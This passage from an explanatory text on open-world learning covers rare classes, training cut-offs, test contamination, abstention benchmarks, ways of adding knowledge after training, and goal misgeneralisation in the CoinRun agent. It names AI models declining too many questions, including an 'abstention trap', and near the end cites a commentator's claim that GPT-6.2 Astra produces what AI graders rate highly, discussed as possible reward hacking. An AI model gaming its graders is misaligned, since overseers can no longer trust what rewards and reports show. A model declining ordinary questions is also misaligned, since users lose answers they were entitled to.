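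*PhantomBench* (2026) supports the same view for language models. It tests them on concepts that don't exist and finds that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real concepts.

Some classes are hard to tell apart however common they are, so frequency is only part of the explanation. A supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* covers 159 expert-labelled pictures of the weasel family. GPT-4o recognised every weasel and every domestic ferret, but only 5 of the 28 European polecats, the ferret's wild ancestor. The largest SigLIP 2 model recognised 22 of the 28.

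### After the training cut-off

Any event that happens after a model's training data ends is new to the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 2026 as the end of that model's knowledge, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* dates its release to September, so its knowledge was about five months old at release. Training data probably also covers the last months before the cut-off thinly, since people keep writing about an event for years.

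Some events after training create new classes, such as a previously unknown product. Others cause concept drift by changing the correct answer to an existing question. For example, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Asked for the newest one, a model whose knowledge ends in April would name an older model unless its instructions or a search corrected it. It might do so with great confidence, because that answer was right throughout its training data. Low confidence can help identify what a model never learned, but confidence is a poor guide to what has changed since training.

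### Has the model seen the test?

Vast training sets also make it hard to build a fair test. If the test questions and answers are on the web, a model may have memorised them. This problem, called contamination, raises the model's score for the same reason as the duplicated test images in the first section.

Kisel and colleagues could check for one form of contamination because their corrected labels were unpublished, so no model had trained on them. Switching from the old labels to the new ones raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.0 points and lowered that of EVA-02, the best network trained on ImageNet, by 0.1. The gap between the two shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. On images whose single correct label differed from the original, EVA-02 was 27% accurate and GPT-4o 38%. The ImageNet-trained networks had evidently learned some of the dataset's mistakes. New labels can't rule out that a model trained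 on the photographs themselves, which have been public for years.

Another answer is to keep the test private. Artificial Analysis has announced a new version of its main index, most of which now uses private data (linked in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Keeping the questions private prevents models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors like those in ImageNet.

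### Declining to answer

A classifier can reject an input, and a language model can say that it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test of how well models do this. The original version has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

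incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

so it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. At maximum effort, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

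A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the answers are wrong. The firm also publishes an index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and the two figures together show roughly how each model divided its answers:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
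| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Which model is best depends on the penalty for errors. The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Carbon leads under that rule. With no penalty, Opus 5.5 would lead with 65. With a ten-point penalty, Argon would have about 27, Carbon 12 and Opus 5.5 −108.

Chow's rule applies here too. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above k/(k + 1). The index uses k = 1, so the threshold is 50%. A model that is 60% sure of each of 100 questions should therefore answer them all. If its confidence is accurate, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for an index of 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. Declining every question would lower both figures to zero. The lowest hallucination rate on one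 of Artificial Analysis' result pages is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

This test differs from detecting a new class in three ways. Most of its questions concern facts that were public well before the models' training ended, and fewer than 2% of the original questions first became answerable in 2025, so it mainly measures whether models recognise what they failed to memorise. Each model's rate is also calculated on a different set of questions, those it got wrong or skipped, while detectors of new classes are all tested on the same new inputs. Finally, the prompt doesn't state the penalty, so a model's rate depends partly on how it interprets "confident".

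The questions in *PhantomBench* are closer to new classes, because no model could have learned about a concept that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* also cites evidence that training models to be helpful makes them less likely to decline to answer, and that training them to reason can make this worse.

Declining to answer can reduce errors, but declining too often makes a model less useful. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of entities such as people and places, compares two small models that each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers for 30.0% and declined the rest, while Gemma-2-9B gave wrong answers for 58.7%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, often enough to limit their usefulness.

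Training can improve the balance. *KARL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to teach small models when to decline to answer. On a standard set of questions, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate by 38.6% and raised accuracy by 4.0% compared with prompting alone. The difficulty is that a model may learn early in training to decline nearly everything, which is called an "abstention trap".

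### Retrieval, long context and new weights

Open-world learning also requires a system to learn the things it has identified as unknown. Language models have three ways to take in something new after training.

Retrieval, such as a web search, can supply a fact or the name of an unfamiliar object when the model needs it. The model must first detect that it needs help, as it must when declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues note that poorly calibrated models search unnecessarily and also fail to search when they should. Models also need some knowledge to search well, for example to understand an acronym in the question. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself, so the model has to search again next time unless the surrounding software saves the result.

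Long context lets a user put the new material in the prompt. An ecologist could include a page from a field guide and some labelled pictures of wolves. GPT-6 Astra accepts a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Willison, who writes a weblog about language models, describes a test in which the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. He reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts up to a million. These scores show that a model can find what is in its context, which is easier than learning to recognise a species from examples there.

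Context can also mislead a model. In the supplement by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o received pictures in batches of ten. Its accuracy on the original labels was 75.8% when the batches mixed classes at random and 86.0% when all ten pictures came from one class, because it tended to give the whole batch the same label. This tendency helps when a camera photographs one herd of deer ten times, but it could make the model mislabel a wolf in the tenth picture. It also means that a model's errors on pictures in the same prompt aren't independent, although the Hoeffding bound requires them to be.

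Only new training changes the model's weights. Developers can continue training on recent text, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. To reduce forgetting, they can replay old text or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. In 2024 Dan Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than retraining all the weights, but also learned less.

Users of a commercial model usually get new weights as a new release, and newer releases aren't better at everything. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months, with a hallucination rate of 59%, up from 50%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code because it left out key facts more often. Forgetting could have caused these declines, but so could a change in what the developers rewarded.

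Of the three, only updating the weights adds a class to the model permanently, and the developer decides when that happens. A model with search and saved notes comes closer to the self-initiated learning that *AI Autonomy* describes. It can learn by saving notes, much as the chatbot CML learned by storing sentences.

### When the skill survives but the goal does not

Agents, which act instead of only answering, can fail under data shift through goal misgeneralisation, which classifiers can't. The agent remains competent in a new setting but uses its skill to pursue an unintended goal.

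Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward during training was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "run to the end" always led to the same reward, so the agent could not have learned to tell the two goals apart, however many such levels it trained on. The coin's position at the end of the level was a spurious correlation, like the desert scrub behind the coyotes. Placing the coin elsewhere in just a few per cent of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

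As with the changed chess rules, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped, because only the arrangement of familiar objects had changed. The agent's competence also hides the problem, which would have been obvious if the agent had failed at the first obstacle.

Recent evidence from large models is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's judgement, based on use and on other people's reactions, and it fits two explanations. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which the graders in training rewarded what users wanted but the model learned some other goal that earned the same rewards. The other, usually called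 reward hacking, is that the graders rewarded the wrong thing and the model learned to produce it.

Better graders would fix reward hacking, but they wouldn't fix goal misgeneralisation unless the training tasks also separated the intended goal from the learned one, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The researchers there knew which coincidence to break. For an assistant that handles millions of kinds of request, nobody has a list of everything that happened to coincide with users' wishes during training.
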